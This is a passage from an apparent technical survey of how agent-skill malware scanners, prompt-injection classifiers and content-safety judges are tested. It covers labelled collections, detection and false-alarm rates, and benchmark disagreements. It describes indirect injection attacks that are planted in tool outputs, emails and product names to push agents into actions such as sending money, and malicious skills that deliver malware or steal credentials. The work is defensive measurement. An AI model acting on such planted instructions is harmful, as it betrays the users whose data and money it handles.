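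The audit provides almost no information about malware. ClawScan rated 0.3% of the registry malicious, and at that rate a pool of 276 would contain about one malicious skill. Even several times that number would be too few to measure how well any scanner catches them. Malicious skills do get past ClawHub's scanners. Unit 42, a security research group, found five that the registry had not blocked between February and May 2026. But the audit's 24.16% is a rate of missed concerns, most of which are probably about disclosure or excessive authority.

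### Errors in human labels

Reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes distort a scanner's measured accuracy. Suppose 40 of 100 skills are bad, and reviewers correctly label 90% of the bad skills and 90% of the harmless ones. They would flag 36 bad skills and 6 harmless ones. A perfect scanner would flag all 40 bad skills, but measured against the reviewers' labels, its precision would be 36 ÷ 40, or 90%, and its sensitivity 36 ÷ 42, or 86%.

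The distortion is much worse when bad skills are rare. If 20 of 1,000 skills are bad, the same reviewers flag 18 of them and 98 harmless ones. The perfect scanner then appears to have a sensitivity of 18 ÷ 116, or 16%. A malware audit therefore needs reviewers who almost never mistake a harmless skill for a malicious one, or outside evidence such as a known theft or a file that analysts have already identified as malicious.

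Disagreement between reviewers gives a minimum for such errors, as it does for scanners. Reviewers can agree on a label for each skill through discussion, but the label may still be wrong. If they disagreed because one is more cautious, the agreed label is a compromise about policy rather than a correction of an error. Kraishan labelled all 414 items alone, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the precision figures depend on one person's judgment.

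How much people disagree also depends on the question. The two researchers who examined repositories for Holzbauer and colleagues agreed that all 18 were benign, but agreed less on how mature the projects were. It is easier still to agree on whether a dependency has a fixed version, since anyone can check the file. Reviewers can't settle whether a skill has more authority than it needs until someone decides how much is acceptable.

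Koc and colleagues suggest that reviewers for a future version of their dataset could record separate facts about each skill instead of a single label. These would include its declared purpose, what it appears to do, the access it needs, where it sends data and how it handles secrets. A registry could then apply its own policy to those facts, and users with a different tolerance for risk could apply theirs. Koc and colleagues would also publish the reviewers' disagreements as a finding, since these would show what people can establish reliably.

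A reviewer who only reads a skill's files cannot establish some facts about it. Such a reviewer could have flagged the compulsory download in "Yahoo Finance" as a concern, but someone had to obtain and analyse the downloaded program to show that the skill was malicious.

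## Tests of skill scanners on labelled collections

The human audit of ClawHub probably included only one or two malicious skills, too few to show how well scanners catch malware. Several research groups have therefore assembled collections of known malicious skills, with harmless ones for comparison. A test on such a collection measures a scanner's sensitivity and false-positive rate directly, but two tests of the same scanner can give very different results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test about three months earlier, the scanner caught 6.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones.

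### Two tests of Cisco's scanner

Both groups took their samples and labels from existing collections. Both drew heavily on the one that Guo, Jia and colleagues published as *MalSkillBench* (2026), which has a confusingly similar name to Wang and colleagues' own. The tests compare as follows:

| | Truong-Le and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills tested | 80 malicious, 60 harmless | 1,501 malicious, 447 harmless |
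| Sources of malicious skills | MalSkillBench and the security company Datadog | 11 collections, the largest being MalSkillBench |
| Sources of harmless skills | MalSkillBench and a curated list on GitHub | Five collections, none of them MalSkillBench |
| What the scanner read | The whole skill | Only the SKILL.md file |
| Language-model stage | Off | Off |
| Decision rule | Flag a skill with at least one alert | Flag a skill with a High or Critical alert |
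| Sensitivity | 91.3% | 6.5% |
| False-positive rate | 55.0% | 0.4% |

Truong-Le and colleagues used 560 of their 700 skills to choose a cut-off for each scanner and kept the other 140 for the test. Two thirds of the skills labelled harmless came from the GitHub list, and nobody had checked those for security, so some of the 33 false alarms could be correct flags.

Wang and colleagues were stricter about labels. They accepted a skill as harmless only if its source offered better evidence than a scanner's pass, so they took no labels from ClawHub's public dataset. Removing duplicates reduced 8,414 malicious records to 7,539 distinct texts. They also dropped 34 texts that were labelled malicious in one place and harmless in another, which left 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. The figures in the table come from a random fifth of these skills. The results for the full collection are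 almost the same, at 6.4% and 0.8%.

The groups also ran different versions of Cisco's program, and Wang and colleagues used an older pattern-matching component than their version calls for. Chance does not plausibly explain the gap, because even with only 80 malicious skills, the 95% interval for the sensitivity Truong-Le and colleagues measured runs from about 83% to 96%.

### How much the decision rule explains

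Wang and colleagues also reported results under a looser rule that flags a skill for a Medium alert. Sensitivity on the full collection rose from 6.4% to 12.7%, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. The looser rule closes only 6 of the 85 percentage points between the two studies' sensitivities. But Truong-Le and colleagues counted every alert, including those below Medium, and Wang and colleagues did not report results for that rule.

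The alert counts from Truong-Le and colleagues suggest that the minimum number of alerts required to flag a skill matters a great deal. The median was one alert per skill for both malicious and harmless skills. Based on their medians and quartiles, a rule requiring two alerts would have caught at most 39 malicious skills instead of 73, and wrongly flagged at most about 15 harmless ones instead of 33.

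The two results could describe the same scanner at different cut-offs. Suppose the scanner gives every skill a suspicion score, and the scores of malicious and harmless skills follow two bell curves of equal width. Wang and colleagues' figures then imply that the centres of the curves are 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations apart. At that distance, a cut-off that flags 55% of harmless skills would catch about 83% of malicious ones, not far below the 91% that Truong-Le and colleagues measured. This estimate is a long extrapolation from cut-offs that flag less than 3% of harmless skills, so it shows only that the decision rule could explain most of the gap.

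### How much the samples explain

Both tests used malicious skills from MalSkillBench, so their results can be compared on that collection alone. Truong-Le and colleagues took 200 malicious skills from it. Across all 700 skills, Cisco's scanner missed at most 24 malicious ones, so it must have caught at least 176 of those 200, or 88%.

Wang and colleagues' collection includes 3,426 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. The scanner caught about 480 malicious skills from all sources. Even if all of those came from MalSkillBench, it would have caught at most 14% of that group, and the same calculation under the looser rule gives at most 28%. The gap in sensitivity therefore remains at least 60 points on skills from the same source. Unless the 200 skills were very unusual, differences between the malicious samples explain little of the gap.

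A more likely cause is the choice of files that the scanner read. In many MalSkillBench samples the malicious code is in a script, but in Wang and colleagues' test Cisco's scanner did not receive the scripts. A miss on such a skill reflects the scope of the test more than the quality of the scanner. Among the conflicts that Wang and colleagues found were four test cases with identical SKILL.md files, two labelled malicious and two harmless, possibly because the labels referred to the surrounding set-up. A scanner that reads only that file could not classify all four correctly.

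Guo and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner on MalSkillBench themselves and got a third result. Without its language-model stage, the scanner caught 35.6% of 3,944 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 384 of 4,000 harmless ones (9.6%). With that stage on, it caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 36.6%. Both detection rates are for the same malicious skills, so the difference between them comes entirely from the scanner's settings.

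The decision rule and the missing files therefore probably explain most of the gap in sensitivity, though the scanner's version may also contribute. To separate these causes, someone would have to rerun Wang and colleagues' test on whole skills and count every alert. The samples may matter more for false alarms, because the two tests took their harmless skills from different sources.

### What a label means when someone has run the skill

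Most labels are based on somebody's judgment of a skill's contents. Guo and colleagues instead required evidence of malicious behavior for 3,214 of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench. They had a language model write 3,757 candidates and gave each to an AI agent in an isolated sandbox. The agent received an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, while monitoring software recorded the files it touched, the programs it started and its network connections. They kept a candidate if the record contained an expected sign of the attack, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the attack had occurred.

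When the attack is in code, this check bases the label on recorded behaviour, such as the skill contacting a particular address or opening a particular file. Anyone can look at the record. A scanner that passes such a skill has missed behaviour that occurred, at least in the sandbox.

The evidence is weaker for the 1,300 skills whose attack consists of written instructions. These attacks leave no trace in the system record, so the skills' labels rest mainly on the second model's reading of the agent's answer. Guo and colleagues also counted a skill as verified if the agent recognised the attack and refused to carry it out. In those cases, "malicious" means that a model identified an attack in the text, which is close to what a language-model scanner does. The second model, GPT-5.4-mini, also powered Cisco's language-model stage in their test, so the labels and Cisco's verdicts could share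 the same mistakes. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label, which makes widespread errors unlikely.

Whether an attack occurs also depends on the agent. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026), which describes the skill-assessment system SkillAudit, tested one set of suspected risks with three combinations of agent and model. The share confirmed ranged from 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 53% with GPT-5.4. With a different agent, MalSkillBench would presumably have included different candidates, so the 543 rejected candidates are not necessarily harmless.

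The remaining malicious skills in MalSkillBench are 703 that attackers had published, which two researchers read and confirmed, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. Nobody ran the 4,000 harmless skills to check them. They are among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed the registry's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. Choosing skills that had passed this screening partly guarantees VirusTotal a low false-positive rate. It flagged only four of them (0.1%), compared with 7.75% of the whole registry in May.

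VirusTotal's sensitivity depends just as heavily on the choice of samples. It caught 87.9% of the 703 published skills but only 21.6% of all the malicious skills, which implies that it caught about 7% of the rest. Two accounts had published 81% of the published skills, and 609 of the 703 deliver malware, which VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the time. It caught three of the 33 published skills that steal credentials. A user worried about repeats of known campaigns could reasonably rely on the 87.9% figure, but it indicates very little about how well VirusTotal catches other attacks.

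### Other scanners and unfamiliar sources

Both groups tested other scanners, none of which combined high sensitivity with a low false-positive rate:

| Scanner and decision rule | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| YARA, 11 or more alerts | Truong-Le and colleagues | 91.3% | 81.7% |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, 6 or more alerts | Truong-Le and colleagues | 32.5% | 28.3% |
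| SkillSpector, "do not install" | Wang and colleagues | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| SkillSpector, caution or worse | Wang and colleagues | 15.1% | 4.2% |
| SkillFortify, Medium alert or worse | Wang and colleagues | 56.6% | 45.1% |

YARA matches files against written rules. It caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner, but its alerts barely help distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones. Harmless skills had 106 alerts on average, and malicious ones had 60. Among the 560 skills used to set the cut-offs, a randomly chosen malicious skill had more alerts than a randomly chosen harmless one 47% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%, and Cisco's scanner reached 72%.

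In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, a Microsoft tool that looks for hidden access routes in software packages, did little better than chance at its cut-off of six alerts. Guo and colleagues tested OSSGadget, the toolkit it belongs to, and found that it flagged 97.3% of malicious skills and 89.7% of harmless ones. The decision rule probably explains much of the difference between the two results, since half or more of the harmless skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test had at least one alert. In both tests the tool flagged harmless skills nearly as often as malicious ones. Moving the cut-off changes how many skills such a tool flags but hardly improves its ability to distinguish malicious skills from harmless ones.

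In that test, SkillSpector ran without its language-model stage and, like the other scanners, read only SKILL.md. The results are therefore a poor guide to its performance on ClawHub, where it flagged 48.7% of all skills. That is far higher than the share of either malicious or harmless skills it flagged in the table.

Wang and colleagues also examined what happens when the test skills come from sources that a detector has not seen before. They trained a simple classifier on the words in SKILL.md files and tested it in two ways. In one test, they divided all the skills at random, so that each large source contributed to both training and testing. In the other, they kept three whole sources out of the training. They ran the ready-made scanners on the same two test sets without retraining them. Each cell gives the share of malicious skills caught, then the share of harmless skills flagged:

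| Detector | Random division | Three separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 96.5% / 9.4% | 95.6% / 62.4% |
| Cisco's scanner | 6.5% / 0.4% | 2.5% / 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 3.3% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.6% |
| SkillFortify | 55.3% / 42.1% | 25.3% / 49.9% |

The classifier still caught nearly all the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 340 of 545 harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in its training sources and treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of danger. One harmless skill appeared unchanged in both tests, and the classifier passed it in the first but flagged it in the second. Duplicated templates don't explain the drop in performance. When Wang and colleagues kept malicious skills with a similar structure on the same side of the training-test split, the false-positive rate stayed at about 9%. Training and testing with equal numbers of malicious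 and harmless skills reduced the rate on separate sources only to 43.3%.

The three scanners were not trained on these sources, so their results changed only because the samples differed. Cisco's sensitivity fell by four points, which is small compared with the 85-point gap between the two tests but more than half of its original sensitivity. SkillFortify did worse than chance on the three sources because it flagged a larger share of harmless skills than of malicious ones. The sources also differ in their mix of labels, and one has no harmless skills. The results therefore can't show how any of these detectors would do on new sources in general.

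### When builders test their own scanner

SkillFortify's overall result hides an even larger difference. One of the three separate sources is SkillFortifyBench, a set of artificial skills connected with the scanner itself. Wang and colleagues reported results with and without it, and subtracting one from the other gives SkillFortify's performance on each part:

| | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
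|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 87 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| The other two sources | 125 of 749 | 272 of 455 |

SkillFortify would have looked almost perfect if tested only on the related collection. Wang and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that the scanner memorised the samples. A simpler explanation is that the test skills contain the kinds of problem the scanner's rules describe.

The published test of SkillAudit's scanner has a similar limitation. The scanner uses a language model to look for 21 types of risk, and its builders had people plant problems of those types in 29 skills. Experts labelled 186 of these problems. According to *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment*, the scanner found 169 of the 186, a sensitivity of 90.9%, and reported 50 problems that were not there. It did best on severe problems, finding 64 of 66, but missed two of the six cases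 of credential access.

SkillAudit's 90.9% and the 91.3% that Truong-Le and colleagues measured for Cisco's scanner measure different things. SkillAudit's figure is the share of planted problems found, and each skill had more than six on average, so the scanner could have missed many of them and still flagged every skill. Fifty of the 186 problems were weaknesses that would not make a skill malicious, such as a missing time limit on network requests. The test is good evidence that the scanner finds the types of problem it was built to find, but it had no set of harmless skills, so it gives no false-positive rate for whole skills.

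Truong-Le and colleagues also tested their own system, which both reads and runs each skill. It caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged only five harmless ones. They developed it on skills from the same sources as the test, and the word classifier's results are a reason to expect more false alarms on skills from other sources.

### From test results to registry counts

In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner flagged 106 of the 140 skills without a language model and 108 with a small one, Qwen3:8B. With the model, it caught five fewer malicious skills and raised seven more false alarms. On a registry, where skills have no labels, the two settings would have looked about equally strict.

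In principle, a labelled test can also turn a registry's flag count into an estimate of how many skills are bad. A scanner's flags are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms, and solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the invented scanner at the start, which flagged 6.5% of 1,000 artifacts, this gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%, which is correct. Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026. The three labelled tests, all without the language-model stage, lead to these estimates:

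| Source of the accuracy figures | Estimated share of bad skills on ClawHub |
|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | −106% |
| Wang and colleagues, full collection | 284% |
| Guo and colleagues | 27% |

Two of the estimates are impossible, so those accuracy figures cannot apply to the scanner as Holzbauer and colleagues ran it on ClawHub. The third is possible but hard to believe as a share of malicious skills, since the registry's final verdict was malicious for only 0.3% of skills in May. Guo and colleagues measured false alarms on popular, screened skills, and a somewhat higher rate on ordinary skills would bring the estimate close to zero.

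Tests on labelled collections disagree for much the same reasons as scanners do. A scanner's published sensitivity depends on its settings, the files it received, the decision rule and the collection, and this combination was different in each test of Cisco's scanner. Labelling errors can add to the disagreement between tests, as wrong verdicts do between scanners.

Precision is even harder to carry over from a test to a registry because it depends on the share of skills that are malicious. Cisco's scanner had a precision of 69% in Truong-Le and colleagues' test, where 57% of skills were malicious, and about 97% on Wang and colleagues' full collection, where 77% were. On a registry where 2% of skills were malicious, the same sensitivities and false-positive rates would give precisions of about 3% and 14%.

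## Prompt-injection classifiers compared across benchmarks

Tests of prompt-injection classifiers can disagree as sharply as tests of skill scanners, even when one researcher runs them all under the same rules. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks. On BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks and ranked first. On AgentDojo, which simulates an AI agent handling office work, banking and travel, it caught 2.1% and ranked thirteenth. Another classifier, Prismor, caught 72.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo but 15.2% on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

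### Tool outputs that are harmless by construction

When an agent calls a tool to read a calendar or look up an order, the text the tool returns can contain an indirect injection. A detector scans each output before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task, so a false alarm can keep the agent from finishing what the user asked for.

AgentDojo and τ-bench both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded what the tools returned, collecting 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks. The simulated data contained no planted attacks, so any flag on these outputs is a false alarm.

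To produce the attacked outputs, Liu planted attack text in the data and ran the same calls again. The outputs that changed were the ones that contained the attack. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the search labelled every output containing one particular attack, out of three, as harmless. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu took instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

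Liu reports the share of attacks each detector catches when its cut-off is set to flag no more than 1% of harmless outputs. The limit is strict because an agent reads far more harmless outputs than attacked ones. If one output in 1,000 carries an attack and a detector catches 80% of attacks, about 7% of the outputs it flags at this limit carry attacks, compared with 0.4% at a false-positive rate of 20%. False alarms also add up within a task, since AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs each. At its normal cut-off, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to disrupt 59.8% of the tasks.

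One of those false alarms came from a task in which the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this message the maximum score of 1.00, while the detectors built for agents do not flag it. The message contains no instruction, so PIGuard's flag is an error under any definition of prompt injection.

PIGuard can miss so many attacks because it gives very high scores to many harmless outputs as well as to many attacks. At its normal cut-off, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. A cut-off high enough to pass nearly all the harmless outputs also passes nearly all the attacks.

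### Which detectors do well where

Liu also tested two general language models as judges. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and judged whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The table shows the judges and seven of the fifteen detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's normal cut-off, and the other columns use the 1% limit.

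| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger model | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
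| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | 4.4% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | not reported | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

These rates imply a minimum for how often two detectors disagree. Horizon-Labs caught about 355 of the 432 attacked outputs from AgentDojo and PIGuard caught about 9, so they must have disagreed on at least 346. On BIPIA they disagreed on at least 1,398 of 2,435 attacked texts, usually because PIGuard caught an attack that Horizon-Labs missed.

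The AgentDojo figures rest on less data than they seem to. Liu's main test has 585 harmless outputs and 432 attacked ones, but together these are only 339 distinct outputs, each replayed with three different attacks. The counts imply that 195 outputs never changed and 144 changed every time. The 1% limit therefore depends on the one or two of those 195 harmless outputs that a detector scores as most suspicious.

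The harmless examples also leave out the clean versions of the 144 outputs that an attacker can reach, and these seem harder to classify. At its normal cut-off, PIGuard wrongly flagged 39 of the 195 unchanged outputs (20%) but 61 of the clean versions of the other 144 (42%). For some detectors, the true false-positive rate at the AgentDojo cut-off is therefore probably above 1%. This could reorder detectors with similar results, but it could not explain an 80-point gap.

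### How far a ranking carries over

Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead:

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, of which BIPIA and AgentDojo rank 53 in the same order and 52 in the opposite order, so the correlation is (53 − 52) ÷ 105, or about 0.01. Knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA is almost no help in guessing which did better on AgentDojo.

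The correlation is 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and neither is statistically significant. With fifteen detectors, unrelated rankings would give a correlation above 0.38 or below -0.38 about one time in twenty, so a modest link is still possible. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender, for example, were among the top three on both agent benchmarks.

False alarms were more consistent. Ranking the detectors by the share of harmless outputs they flag gives a significant correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. The rates themselves can still change a great deal, and Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose are poor predictors of the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

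*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also reports that the best detector depends on the test. Larger neural models did best on prompts like those in training and on the main set of unfamiliar prompts, but a simple model based on word counts remained competitive on a set with harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

### What the detectors had seen in training

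Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs disclose enough about their training data for an audit. Liu searched PIGuard's published data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA text. The search ignored spacing and capitalization but otherwise found only exact matches, so it gives a minimum for the overlap.

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as whole emails with and without an attack. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half, 6 of the 50 code attacks and 31% of the clean emails. It contained none of the test-half attacks, which are the only ones counted in the 95.1%; the figure for both halves together is 97.9%. PIGuard had therefore not memorised the test-half attacks it caught, but its training data included the same kind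 of text with the same kind of attack inserted.

InjecAgent provides the opposite case, in which PIGuard's training data included the attack but not the setting. The data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 instructions, each in a short prompt rather than in a tool output. When Liu placed all 62 in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on the instructions gave no measurable advantage, though a comparison with only nine new instructions could miss a small one.

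Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool responses containing planted instructions. Liu found no text from AgentDojo's attacks, InjecAgent or BIPIA in the five relevant sources, yet the detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs, and that whether it has seen an attack's wording matters much less.

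Changes to form alone can alter how often a classifier raises false alarms. AgentDojo returns data as a list of field names and values. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed. Sheltron accepts a label that describes where a text came from. On τ-bench, it flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs when they were labelled "other", but only 4.4% when the same outputs were labelled as tool results.

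*PIDS-Bench* supports the same conclusion. It altered harmless prompts about security by wrapping them in a data format, padding them with other text or giving them an official-looking opening. Four published detectors flagged 22% to 100% of the altered prompts, compared with 15% to 80% of a larger set of harmless security prompts in plain form. This suggests that vocabulary causes many of the false alarms and that form adds more.

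The evidence that form also decides which attacks a detector catches is less complete. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo attacks at the 1% limit. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent data, but it caught only 20.1%, while the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, whose documentation mentions no such training, caught 69.4%. The detectors also differ in size, age and design, and Liu could audit only two of them. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same attacks, written as short prompts for one copy and placed inside tool outputs for the other.

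An audit in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) fits Liu's account. The team tested its own detector on 4,417 Russian injection attempts and found that at least 27.1% of the set overlapped the detector's training data. The detector missed only four attempts, so it also caught nearly all of those with no known overlap. It caught 88% of the English versions of the same attempts. Its training data was mainly Russian text, which may explain the difference better than memorisation does. The choice of tests also affected its rank among 35 models, which fell from third to fifth when the team left out the three test sets it had built.

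### Holding out a whole dataset

Liu's audit depends on what developers publish. Fomin (2026), in the ICLR workshop paper *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this problem by training new classifiers that use a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. Fomin combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and compared two tests. The usual test used prompts from the same datasets as the training data, while the strict test used a dataset left out of training. *Malicious SkillBench* made a similar comparison for skills, but Fomin left out each dataset in turn.

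The main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the strict one. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points from the usual test to the strict one.

The average drop in accuracy hides large differences between datasets. In six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by between 1 and 25 percentage points when Fomin held the whole dataset out of training. One of the six contains only harmless emails from the energy company Enron. Accuracy on it fell from 99.2% to 82.6%, so the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

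One likely cause is that the classifiers learn to recognise datasets. Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Several datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises one of them can label its prompts correctly. This can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources failed to close the gap.

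A classifier's performance also depends on the language model it is built on. In the strict tests on InjecAgent, the training data contained none of its attacks. The classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them, and the one based on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

### When the benchmark asks a different question

Some classifiers score low because a benchmark falls outside what they were built to detect, not because its text is unfamiliar. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped public data, but scored zero on the newer JBB-Behaviors set. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But JBB-Behaviors appears to contain plain harmful requests, which need not include any attempt to override instructions, so a detector that looks for such attempts would not be expected to flag them. Fomin's results support this explanation,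 since ProtectAI v2 caught none of the harmful requests in that study but 73.6% of the jailbreaks, which try to get round a model's safety training.

The contrast between Liu's benchmarks also comes partly from the kinds of attack they include. Every AgentDojo attack tries to make the agent take an action, such as sending money, while some BIPIA attacks only ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these harmless requests, the next best detector 39%, and every other approach at most 20%. Whether such a request counts as an attack depends partly on the definition. Meta's requires an explicit attempt to override instructions, which fits AgentDojo's attacks better than many of BIPIA's.

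A judge's scope depends on the wording of its prompt. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four differently worded prompts and tested each on the same mix of indirect injections and harmless text:

| Prompt | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

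The last prompt also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. Liu used only one prompt for the judges, so the judges' results are weak evidence of how well the same models would do with another.

### Three judges of harmful content

Unlike prompt-injection classifiers, content-safety judges decide whether a model's answer is harmful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five language models 346 harmful questions, with and without documents to draw on. Three published judges then labelled the answers and flagged similar shares overall: 14.1% for Meta's Llama Guard 3, 16.9% for Google's ShieldGemma and 19.6% for the Allen Institute's WildGuard.

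Cohen's kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs with ShieldGemma. Because the classifiers flagged answers at different rates, the highest possible kappa was about 0.8 for the first pair and 0.9 for the others. Llama Guard and WildGuard therefore reached about 82% of their maximum, and the pairs with ShieldGemma about 53%. These kappas and flag rates imply that Llama Guard and WildGuard disagreed on about one answer in ten, and each of the other pairs on about one in seven.

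ShieldGemma's lower agreement has a clear pattern. The table shows the share of answers each judge flagged in five of the twenty categories:

| Type of harm | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

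ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None obviously covers fraud, so its passes on fraud probably reflect its scope. All three judges should cover chemical weapons, but ShieldGemma flagged about twice as many answers on that topic as Llama Guard did. Without a reference standard, we can't tell which was more accurate. Indira Saravanan and Fraser advise choosing a judge that matches the harms an application is likely to face, and using several where possible.

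*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has examples of both a difference in scope between two safety judges and an error by one of them. Llama Guard flagged the reply "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable" because it mentions a dangerous subject, while a judge based on a Qwen model passed it as a refusal. Each verdict is reasonable for what that judge measures. But Llama Guard also called 45% of empty replies unsafe, apparently in reaction to the user's request. Those verdicts are wrong because an empty reply can't contain anything harmful.

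### Why these kappas can't be lined up

Kappa also depends on how common flags are, so the judges' kappas of 0.47 to 0.66 don't show that they agree about ten times as well as ClawHub's scanners, whose kappas were 0.05 to 0.08. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing attacks on language models, compared WildGuard with a GPT-5.2 judge on two sets of answers. One set came from direct harmful requests, which models nearly always refuse, and the other from longer attacks, which often succeed.

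| | Direct requests | Longer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,175 | 290 |
| Raw agreement | 97.3% | 77.9% |
| Chance agreement implied by kappa | about 94% | about 53% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The two judges disagreed eight times as often on the second set, yet kappa barely changed. When nearly every answer is harmless, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa as much as many disagreements do on a balanced set.

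Flag rates explain much of the gap in kappa between the judges and the two ClawHub pairs that include SkillSpector. They can't explain the low kappa between VirusTotal and static analysis, because the highest kappa possible for that pair is about the same as for the pairs with ShieldGemma.

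## Code scanners run on the same programs

Code scanners look for flaws that would let an attacker misuse a program. Researchers often run them on code written by language models and report the share of flagged programs as the rate of insecure code. That rate can vary greatly between scanners. Short programs are easier to check than skills, because reviewers can look for one named flaw or testers can attack the running program.

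Four scanners appear in most of these studies. Bandit, a free tool for Python, parses a program and looks for risky calls. Semgrep checks code against rules written much like the code they describe. CodeQL, from GitHub, stores the code in a database and can trace how data moves through the program, for example from a web request to a database query. CodeGuru is Amazon's scanner.

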